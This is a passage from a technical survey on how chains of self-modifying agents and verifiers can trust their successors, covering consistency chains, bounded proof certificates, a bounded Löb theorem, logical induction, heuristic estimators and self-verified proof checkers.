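Despite these losses, every agent's theory remains stronger than PA. Each T_n proves Con(PA), because it proves that T_(n+1), which contains PA, is consistent. T_(n+1) also proves Con(PA), so T_n proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Repeating the argument shows that every theory in the chain contains PA_ω, the union of all the finite levels of the consistency tower. The agents also lose no provably total functions, because adding true Π1 axioms to PA doesn't make any more functions provably total.

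Fallenstein argued that the proof-theoretic ordinals of the theories in the chain must eventually stop changing. Each theory T_n contains T_(n+1), so its ordinal is at least as high. The ordinals therefore never rise, and such a sequence can fall only finitely many times. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has ordinal ε0, but had not had time to check.

The conjecture is true for the usual proof-theoretic ordinal. Each T_n is PA plus a true Π1 axiom, and by the earlier argument with a shortened ordering, adding such an axiom leaves the ordinal at ε0. Walsh (2021), in *A characterization of ordinal analysis*, states a more general theorem, commonly attributed to Kreisel, for theories that can refer to sets of numbers.

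A constant ordinal is weak evidence that the agents keep their strength. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) notes that PA and PA + Con(ZF) have the same ordinal, where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. So an agent could lose the ability to certify set theory without any change in this ordinal.

The conjecture is false on a finer measure. Joosten (2012), in *Π^0_1-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic*, counts the rounds of consistency over EA needed to obtain all of a theory's Π1 theorems. Each level of consistency over PA adds ε0 to this count, and every T_n contains all the finite levels, so its value is at least ε0·ω. These values cannot fall forever either, so beyond some point even the finer measure assigns the same ordinal to theories that prove different Π1 sentences.

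### What the builders have to accept

A laboratory that builds such agents cannot use ZFC alone to show that the chain never breaks, because showing this requires Con(ZFC). Suppose ZFC had a contradiction, and the first one had code N. Then T_N would be PA. By D, PA would prove the consistency of T_(N+1), which contains PA, so PA would be inconsistent. D and Con(PA) therefore imply Con(ZFC). Since ZFC proves Con(PA), it cannot prove D unless it is inconsistent. No T_n can prove D either, because ZFC proves everything that T_n does.

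The agents' safety depends much less on ZFC. A reply to *Waterfall Truth Predicates* points out that, for a similar chain, ZFC can also carry out the last step of the consistency proof. The same is true here, so ZFC proves T0 consistent without assuming its own consistency. If ZFC were inconsistent, T0 would be PA_N for some N. The agents up to A_N would still act on sound proofs, and the only failure would be that A_N could not approve a successor. N would probably be enormous. If we number strings in order of length, using an alphabet of ten symbols, and the shortest proof of a contradiction takes 100 symbols, its code has about 100 digits. An agent that replaced itself once a second would need longer than the present age of the universe to reach that point.

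Fallenstein also gives a version that does not mention ZFC, replacing ψ(n) with "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in T0". If T0 were inconsistent and its first contradiction had code N, T0 would be PA_N. So anyone who believes that every finite stage PA_N is consistent can conclude that T0 is consistent and that the chain never breaks. People who think the axioms of PA are true already have grounds to believe that the finite stages are consistent.

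The axioms are still artificial in both versions. Whether a number encodes a contradiction has nothing to do with trains or barriers, and nobody would accept the axiom of T_n without first seeing the proof that the whole chain is consistent. Walsh describes natural theories, those that arise in ordinary mathematical practice, as apparently free of endless descents. A laboratory that wants more familiar axioms could start its agents at PA_N with N = 10^100, which also has a short definition and would let them approve 10^100 replacements before reaching PA. For any agent that will actually run, the endless chain offers little practical advantage over this finite one. It is mainly of theoretical interest, because it shows that Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not force a chain of sound verifiers to end when each needs to trust the next only about Π1 claims.

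Both chains also require the theory to change at every replacement. A_n can approve a successor that uses T_(n+1), but not an exact copy of itself, because T_n does not prove Con(T_n). *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post written after a later workshop at the institute, calls it undesirable for an agent to want to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. The post adds that an agent without self-trust cannot rely on a difficult theorem it wrote in a notebook a week ago, even if it can prove that it would have written down only what it had proved. It also cannot save time by imitating an exact copy that has already solved the same problem.

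One commenter thought that agents should not imitate their copies. If each agent could justify an action by pointing to another, they might all take an action that none of them had checked. The post's author then restricted the problem to a copy known to have made the decision on its own. Even then, the agents in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain cannot rely on the copy's proof, because the copy uses the same theory they do.

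## Guarantees about proofs of limited length, 1986–2026

The agents in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain cannot approve exact copies of themselves, because no consistent theory can prove that none of its proofs, of any length, reaches a contradiction. But a real verifier has limited time and memory. If it never checks a proof longer than a trillion symbols, a guarantee that no proof up to that length reaches a contradiction would be enough. A theory can prove such guarantees about itself, but the proofs get longer as the limit rises.

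### What a theory can prove about its own short proofs

Let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, then for any particular n, Con_T(n) can be proved in T by checking every string of up to n symbols. That proof is impractically long, since an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10^100 strings of length 100 alone.

In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of polynomial length that no T-proof of n symbols ends in a contradiction. Polynomial length means that the proofs grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Pudlák showed in 1986 that such proofs exist for a wide class of theories, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). T cannot define truth for all its formulas, but a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and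 T can define truth for those. T then proves that the axioms are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. The lengths of the definition and the argument grow only polynomially with n.

Friedman had already shown that for each theory T there is some ε > 0 such that every proof of Con_T(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The argument adapts Gödel's. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence stating that it has no proof in T of at most n symbols. If T is consistent, this sentence is true, so every proof of it in T has more than n symbols. But T can derive it quickly from a bounded consistency statement, so that statement cannot have a very short proof either. For theories with finitely many axioms and a convenient rule for naming objects, Pudlák later showed that the shortest proof has between n/log² n and n symbols, up to constant factors.

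Writing the number n takes only about log n symbols. As *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out, the shortest proof of Con_T(n) is therefore exponentially longer than the sentence itself. Gödel's second theorem follows, because if T proved Con(T), substituting n into that proof would prove Con_T(n) in about log n symbols, fewer than the shortest proof needs when n is large.

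A bounded certificate of consistency covers the railway barriers only for a limited time. Suppose T0 has proved Con_T1(n), and T1 has a short proof that the barriers are never up while a train passes. If the barriers failed at step t, T1 could prove the failure by simulating the software up to that step, which would contradict its safety proof. T0 can therefore rule out only failures whose simulation fits within n symbols. For example, if n is 10^12, each simulated step takes 100 symbols, and the software runs 1,000 steps per second, the certificate covers about four months. Pudlák's truth definitions also support a certificate with no time limit, namely that any safety claim with a proof of at most n symbols is true.

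Neither certificate is evidence that T is reliable if it is proved only in T, and the same is true of a theory's proof of its own full consistency. The certificates are useful to someone who already trusts T and wants an agent that reasons in T to be able to rely on a copy of itself.

### Certifying a stronger theory

The required proofs seem to be much longer if the successor uses a stronger theory. Suppose the builder uses T and its successor uses T + Con(T). According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), the only known proofs in T that the successor's theory is consistent up to proof length n formalise the brute-force search, so their length is exponential in n. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of these consistency statements.

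Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats Pudlák's statement as a conjecture, but derives a consequence from it. Let φ be a true axiom from which T can prove Con(T). A contradiction in T + Con(T) becomes a contradiction in T + φ if we replace each use of Con(T) with its proof from φ. Polynomial-length certificates for T + φ would therefore give polynomial-length certificates for T + Con(T). If the conjecture holds, a builder has no such certificates for any successor of this kind that could certify the builder. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* explains that, in practice, such a result would mean that any certificate short enough to read rules out only contradictions much shorter than the certificate.

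Part of the difference between the two cases does not depend on a conjecture. A program can write out T's proof of Con_T(n) for each n, and even a weak theory proves that the program always succeeds. T cannot prove of any program that it writes out a T-proof of Con_{T+Con(T)}(n) for every n. If it could, T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency, because T + Con(T) proves that T's Π1 theorems are true.

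However, some stronger successors have short certificates. Pavel Hrubeš showed that for a suitable theory S and any theory T extending it, there is a true Π1 sentence φ that T cannot prove, although S has polynomial-length certificates for S + φ. His φ is an artificial sentence that refers to its own proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a less contrived example, in which PA has polynomial-length certificates for PA plus a weakened form of Con(PA).

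*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem of Jan Krajíček and Pudlák about whether one theory can give short proofs that each consistent theory has no proof of a contradiction up to any given length. Such a theory exists exactly when propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", has an optimal proof system, one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) reports a widespread belief that no optimal system exists. If one did, a single verifier could certify any consistent successor for proofs of limited length, however strong the successor was. Whether one exists is a question in computational complexity that Gödel's theorem does not settle.

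### Löb's theorem with a length limit

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In what follows, □_k A means "A has a proof of at most k symbols". The theorem concerns a theory S that can express every computable function, represents the number k in about log k symbols, and allows abbreviations in proofs. It also requires a function E that limits the length of self-verification. Whenever A has a proof of at most k symbols, S can prove □_k A in at most E(k) symbols, and S can prove that this is so.

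Let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Critch's theorem is that if S proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof follows Löb's but also keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
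2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. S can prove that it does in E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f(k) symbols.
3. By the assumption about S, p(k) is then true. This establishes ψ(k) for every large k.
4. The argument so far is a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. By step 2, p(k) is true.

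A length limit therefore does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Let p(k) be the statement that raising the barriers now is safe for the next k steps. Suppose an agent could prove, with a single proof covering every k, that p(k) is true whenever a successor limited to proofs of k symbols proves it. The agent's theory would then prove p(k) for every sufficiently large k even with a train on the crossing, which no sound theory can do.

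For any single k, the theory can still prove "if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k)", a certificate that would be impossible without the length limit. But it needs a new proof for each k, and these proofs generally get longer as k grows. When p(k) is a contradiction, Friedman's lower bound limits how short they can be.

Critch thought it reasonable to expect, but did not prove, that E is linear, meaning at most a constant multiple of k. A number can encode a proof in space proportional to the proof's length, and checking a step mostly means comparing strings.

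### A proved limit on the cost of self-verification

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the estimate with a proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They study programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate.

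Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k, the limit on proof length, is large enough, even though they might seem bound to wait for each other and then defect. If "both cooperate" has a proof within the limit, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. The theory can prove this implication for every k, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the proof exists once k is large enough. Löb's theorem is also what stops an agent from trusting its successor in general.

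Duclaux and colleagues use PA with two extra symbols for the players' actions, and measure a proof's length in symbols. They prove that E grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. Verifying this bound in the proof checker Lean took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of code. A polynomial bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is about a power of log k. When f(k) is k, the theorem requires k to outgrow (log k)^16, which it eventually does.

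That may not happen until k is enormous. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, k overtakes (log k)^16 for good only at about 3.5 × 10^32. The true degree may be far lower than 16, which is only an upper limit. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists an explicit threshold for cooperation as an open problem, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k at which particular pairs of programs cooperate.

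Proving that a search found nothing can take more work than the search itself. This matters for an overseer that approves a controller unless it finds a proof of a fault. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a similar program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, the program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because the proof is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

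To predict what such an overseer will approve, another verifier may have to prove that the overseer's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can exceed the overseer's own length limit. Their program AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot itself will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proved sentence would be false, so in a sound theory the search fails and AntiBot defects. Any proof in that theory that AntiBot defects must be longer than k symbols, because the search would have found one within the limit.

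Their analysis of twelve programs settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings. In each of the other nine, showing that a certain search succeeds would also show that the theory can prove, in about n symbols, that none of its own proofs of up to about n symbols reaches a contradiction. Friedman's lower bound allows such a short proof, but nobody knows whether one exists for this theory.

### Costs over many levels

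Proof length grows fastest when each verifier proves only that the verifier below has a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that proving that a proof exists squares its length. If T3 proves the barriers safe in 1,000 symbols, T2 needs 10^6 symbols to prove that T3's proof exists, T1 needs 10^12 to prove that T2's exists, and T0 needs 10^24 to prove that T1's exists. At one byte per symbol, T0's proof would fill a trillion one-terabyte drives. Even if each level multiplied the length only by ten, twenty levels would turn a 1,000-symbol proof into one of 10^23 symbols.

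Passing the original proof along avoids this growth. Each verifier checks the same 1,000 symbols, so twenty verifiers do twenty short checks. This works only if they all accept the axioms the proof uses and the proof already exists. But an agent that approves a successor needs a guarantee about proofs the successor has not yet written.

Bounded certificates can provide that guarantee for a successor that uses the same theory, but perhaps only for a few replacements. Suppose a certificate for proofs of up to n symbols takes n² symbols. An agent that can handle proofs of 10^24 symbols can then approve a successor limited to 10^12. That successor can approve one limited to 10^6, which can approve one limited to 1,000. To approve a successor with the same limit, an agent would need a certificate no longer than the proofs it covers. It is still unknown whether even a consistency certificate can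 be that short for the theory that Duclaux and colleagues use.

A laboratory can build a chain with many more levels if each theory proves the full consistency of a weaker one below it. Once T0 has proved Con(T1), it can derive the bounded version for any n with about log n further symbols, so raising the limit barely lengthens the proof. The proof lengths for successive links also add up instead of compounding, provided T0 receives the original certificates, because T0 proves that T1's certificate for T2 exists, then that T2's certificate for T3 exists, and so on, without nesting one of these statements inside another. If each certificate has 1,000 symbols and the squaring rule holds, a hundred links take about 10^8 symbols.

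## Trust as a degree of belief, 2013–2025

A verifier that reasons in a theory either proves a claim or leaves it open. It could instead assign probabilities, such as 0.999 for the claim that the barriers are never up while a train passes. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern proof, so their limits might not apply to a system that only estimates how likely it is to be right, and such a system might be able to trust itself and its successors.

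### A probability assignment that describes itself

Arithmetic cannot define its own truth, but in 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can contain a nearly exact description of its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which presents it as an alternative to leaving paradoxical sentences without a truth value.

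*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the construction. Let T be a theory such as ZFC, and let P assign a number to every sentence. P is coherent if it comes from a weighting of T's models, the mathematical structures in which T's axioms hold. P(φ) is then the total weight of the models in which φ is true, so every theorem has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0. Now add a symbol P* to the language, intended to stand for P itself. The reflection scheme requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, that

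if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P*(φ) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, for example, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P*(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and to the same statement with any narrower interval around 0.7. It need not give probability 1 to the statement that P*(φ) is exactly 0.7.

This small gap avoids the liar paradox. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that is equivalent to "P*(H) is below 0.5". If P(H) were below 0.5, the scheme would give probability 1 to "P*(H) is below 0.5", which is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.5, the same reasoning would make it 0. So P(H) is 0.5. Every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides, so the scheme doesn't determine whether P*(H) is below 0.5. If the scheme used closed intervals, we could set both a and b to 0.5. P*(H) would then be 0.5 with probability 1, which would make P(H) equal to 0 rather than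 0.5.

The 2013 construction makes P give probability 1 to a false sentence about itself. Let G be equivalent to "P*(G) is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the scheme would give that statement, and therefore G, probability 1. So P(G) must be 1, which makes G false of P. The Kaplan–Montague paradox shows that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that whatever is certain is true, and the second is that whatever one can prove is certain. The 2013 construction gives up the first. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, a 2022 paper on self-applied probability, relates such choices to the paradox.

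P also gives probability 1 to the statement that P*(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, so in almost all the models to which P gives weight, P*(G) falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P that satisfies the scheme gives all its weight to non-standard models, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, a claim like "a later agent will press the button" can be true because an agent presses it on an infinitely distant day, even if nobody presses it on any ordinary day.

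### An existence proof without an algorithm

The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof maps each coherent assignment Q to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about Q. The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, so P satisfies the scheme.

The proof does not give a method for finding P, and no program can approximate P as closely as we like. If one could, we could go through all sentences in order and add each sentence or its negation to a list. At each step, we would use the program to find a choice that has positive joint probability with the earlier ones. The resulting list would be a computable, consistent theory that extends T and settles every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

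P also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that P* is coherent and satisfies the scheme. If it did, the argument about G would work inside the language, showing that if P*(G) were below 1, it would be 1. P would then give probability 1 to "P*(G) is 1" and so probability 0 to G, although P(G) is 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that coherence together with a version of the reflection principle cannot be given any positive probability. Its author had hoped that a system could give its own reflection principle some probability and then gain reflective power by repeatedly conditioning on it.

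The announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautioned that the Löbian obstacle remained. To overcome it, researchers would still need a computable version of the logic and a worked example of an agent that uses that version to modify itself.

### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount in *Understanding Trust*. The probabilistic version replaces "T proves A" with "A has probability above 0.9". If it held, a system could prove "if A has probability above 0.9, then A" only if it could prove A.

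A counterexample takes A to be "0 = 1". Suppose the system proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that "0 ≠ 1" has probability above 0.9. Then it proves that "0 = 1" has probability below 0.1. It also proves "if '0 = 1' has probability above 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it has proved the condition false. But a consistent system does not prove 0 = 1. The corresponding statement about provability, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", amounts to Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove.

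When degrees of belief replace provability, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails because it relies on the condition that if A is provable, it is provably provable. A system that assigns A a probability of 0.9 can be sure only that it assigns A a probability above 0.9 − b, for every b above 0, but the proof needs b to be 0.

The failure of Löb's theorem removes one possible obstacle to self-trust but does not provide a system that trusts itself. An agent also cannot sensibly assume that every claim to which it gives a probability above 0.9 is true, since some will be false. It needs the weaker principle that claims to which it will later give probability 0.9 are about 90 per cent likely to be true.

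### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a computable system that satisfies a version of this principle. The system treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The price of the share in a sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the system's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover lists the theorems of a theory such as PA.

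Traders buy and sell these shares. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can then buy one share a day and, once the prover has listed the theorem, make a guaranteed profit of 50 cents on each. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across all assignments of truth values that the theorems listed so far allow. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

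Trades must vary continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and no price would balance the market. With continuous trades, there is a price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. If there is one such sentence for each day, their prices converge to 50 cents.

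The algorithm combines all efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. On day n it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. Since these amounts add up to less than $1, no efficient trader can exploit the market. The prices are computable, unlike the 2013 assignment, because they need to be coherent only in the limit.

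### Belief in a theory's consistency

As before, let Con_PA(k) be the sentence "no proof in PA of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f,

P_n(Con_PA(f(n))) tends to 1 as n grows.

The function f can grow so fast that nobody could check every proof of up to f(n) symbols. The same result holds for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories much stronger than the inductor's own. For example, if ZFC is consistent, an inductor that learns from PA's theorems comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC within f(n) symbols, even though no consistent verifier that reasons in PA could prove Con(ZFC).

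Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this is unimpressive on its own, since a program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would do the same. But that program might take a very long time to find a contradiction in an inconsistent theory. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then.

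The price of the unbounded sentence Con(PA) instead converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, collecting endlessly many shares for at most $1. PA never rules out that each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader who bets against the sentence keeps the price from tending to 1.

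Suppose the railway crossing software is safe but PA cannot prove it. The probability an inductor assigns to the barriers ever being up with a train on the crossing converges to a value above 0. But for any computable f, the probability it assigns at stage n to this happening within f(n) steps tends to 0. The inductor can therefore come to expect safety over any period a program can specify, while remaining unsure that the software will always be safe.

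### Belief in later beliefs

An inductor's price for a sentence also comes to match the price it expects to set later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for efficiently generated sequences of sentences φ_n and for a wide range of schedules f that assign a later day f(n) to each day n. Their theorem on self-trust goes further. Roughly,

P_n(φ_n, given that P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) is at least p, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

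So if the inductor learned that it would later assign a probability above 95 per cent to the barriers being safe, it would now assign that a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "given that the later price is above p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 around p, because a sharp threshold would make the theorem false. For example, let φ_n be the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is at least 0.5, φ_n is false, so the inductor's current probability for φ_n given such a price should be near 0, however high the price is. The theorem therefore lets the inductor trust its later prices in general and still disagree with them about paradoxical sentences.

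This self-trust extends to any scheduled later day, but not to the limit. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* considers a standard inductor over PA with an extra rule that sets every price to 0 forever if PA turns out to be inconsistent. The rule never takes effect, but it lets PA prove that the prices converge. The inductor's price for an obvious truth tends to 1, but its expectation of that price's limit tends only to its probability that PA is consistent, which is below 1. The post leaves open whether another inductor could avoid this. A reply proposed one, but its author later found a false step in the argument.

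The theorem also covers only later days of the same market, not a successor that sets its prices with a different program. An inductor does not choose actions, so it would be only one part of an agent that approves successors.

### Why the guarantees have no deadline

Suppose that on day 1,000 an inductor gives the barriers a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe. The theorems don't establish whether the engineers should believe that number. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one can replace an inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense and the result is still a logical inductor, so its prices on all of the first thousand days could be wrong.

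No program can compute, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which φ's price stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. If one could, we could find out whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while also looking for a day, after the computed one for some ε, when the price was at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If not, its price converges to something below 1, so the second succeeds for a small enough ε. This would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for a consistent theory like PA.

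The proof rules out a deadline that works for every sentence, but useful deadlines may still exist for restricted classes of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and leave open the trade-off between its running time and how quickly it converges.

### Estimates that arguments can revise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took a different approach to uncertainty about mathematics. They proposed a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, the estimator always gives an answer and may revise it when it receives another argument.

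The default assumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless an argument connects them. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/ln² N such pairs up to N. Accounting for the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, and for similar facts about other divisors, raises the estimate by about 30 per cent. The assumption fails badly for x and x + 1. It predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs are both prime, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

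An estimator's output is itself a quantity, so the estimator can also predict what it will output after seeing more arguments. A self-trusting estimator's current estimate would match that prediction, much as a logical inductor's price comes to match its expected later price. Whether a satisfactory estimator exists is still an open question. Christiano and colleagues listed six desirable properties but knew of no estimator that has them all. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate.

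They also do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Suppose two sensors at the crossing share a power supply, which makes joint failures more likely, but each has a backup that starts when the other fails, which makes joint failures less likely. An estimator that accounts for only the power supply may end up further from the truth than one that accounts for neither fact. So a successor that uses every argument its predecessor used, and more, may still produce worse estimates in some cases.

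### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results, rather than the proof-based agents of 2013. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Their theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches, concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

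In the first version they consider, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. They assume the world is fair, meaning results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. Every plan that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is easy because the agent never has to trust a later decision. This version violates the Vingean principle, since the agent works out everything its later self will do.

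A second version chooses each response separately, when it receives the observation, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first press, and receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red, although two greens would earn more. It would then have a reason to modify itself, so any theorem about this version must rule out such cases.

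Their main result lets an agent trust later choices that it cannot predict. Suppose a railway controller can rewrite its code in the morning to force a particular response to an evening signal. The theorem limits each modification to one response, which cannot itself be another modification.

1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, forcing the response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it, given that the controller would respond that way anyway.
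2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action without rewriting and an evening response.
3. The controller is assumed to expect at least as much value from leaving the evening response to whatever maximises the value of the combination.
4. It is also assumed to be certain that the best evening response considered separately is the one that belongs to this best combination.
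5. Finally, it is assumed to know that it will choose its evening response by this rule. So some morning action without rewriting is at least as good as rewriting.

Much of the argument depends on the third step. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also has to calculate expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 reflection scheme might make this consistent, but no program can compute the probability assignment it requires. Logical induction is computable, but the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its early beliefs to judge every later choice. Demski and colleagues suggest several extra conditions on those beliefs but do not prove that they are enough.

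The theorem shows only that, by the controller's own estimates, modifying itself is no better than leaving itself alone. It does not establish that the controller is safe, because a controller that is wrong about the barriers, or that places no value on trains, could meet every assumption and preserve its faults.

### How risk grows along a chain

When certificates are proofs, uncertainty about the top theory does not grow as it passes down the chain, however long the chain is. If the engineers are 99.9 per cent confident that T0 is consistent, they can be at least as confident in the lowest theory's claims of the form "this never happens".

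Confidence falls along a chain when each link rests on separate, fallible evidence. If each approval has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that at least one of n approvals is wrong is at most nε, whether or not the errors are independent. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per link, the total risk over a hundred links is at most 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, the total is about 9.5 per cent over a hundred links and about 63 per cent over a thousand.

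The total risk of an endless chain can stay small if the risk per link shrinks fast enough. If the first link has a risk of 0.5 per cent and each later link has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 1 per cent. But the twentieth link must have a risk of about one in a hundred million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 million independent trials without a failure.

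Logical induction provides no such schedule. Its errors eventually vanish, but at no known rate, so nobody can add them up along a chain that starts on a particular day. An inductor can partly avoid the problem by trusting a distant future day without relying on the days between.

The risk per link is also easy to underestimate. Suppose a checker approves every sound successor and only 1 per cent of faulty ones, but 99 of every 100 candidates are faulty. Of those 100, it approves the one sound candidate and, on average, about one faulty one, so an approved successor has roughly a 50 per cent chance of being faulty. A laboratory whose candidates are mostly faulty therefore needs a much stricter checker than one whose candidates are mostly sound.

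Shared faults make a long chain less risky than independent faults would, but they remove much of the benefit of having several checkers examine the same successor. If a hundred links can fail only through the same flaw, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is 0.1 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent if each link had that chance of failing independently. Suppose three checkers each miss 1 per cent of a successor's faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only once in a million. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, they jointly miss at least 0.5 per cent of faults, about 5,000 times as many. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 0.5 per cent.

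## Proof checkers verified by proof checkers, 2006–2026

The verifiers that people have already chained together include proof checkers, programs that read a proof in a formal language and accept it only if every step follows a fixed rule. Engineers use them to verify critical hardware and software, so a fault in a checker can let a faulty design through. Harrison (2006) asked "Who checks the checker?" in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*.

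Such faults do occur. Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the prover had a bug. Early versions of the HOL prover sometimes failed to rename variables. Given "for every x, some y is greater than x", a prover with this fault might substitute y for x and conclude that some y is greater than itself.

### Checking a proof instead of trusting the prover

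A prover may need to be large and complicated to find proofs, but a checker only has to recognise valid ones. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes two ways to exploit this difference. The prover can write out its complete proof for a small separate program to check, or it can contain a small kernel, the only part of the program that can create theorems. A bug outside the kernel may then stop the prover from finding a proof, but cannot make it accept an invalid one. The HOL Light prover's kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

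A finished proof can pass through any number of checkers that accept its axioms. No checker has to be stronger than another, and Löb's theorem does not apply, because no checker has to prove that all of another's theorems are true. Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them, especially if different people wrote them, but it does not make the axioms more credible.

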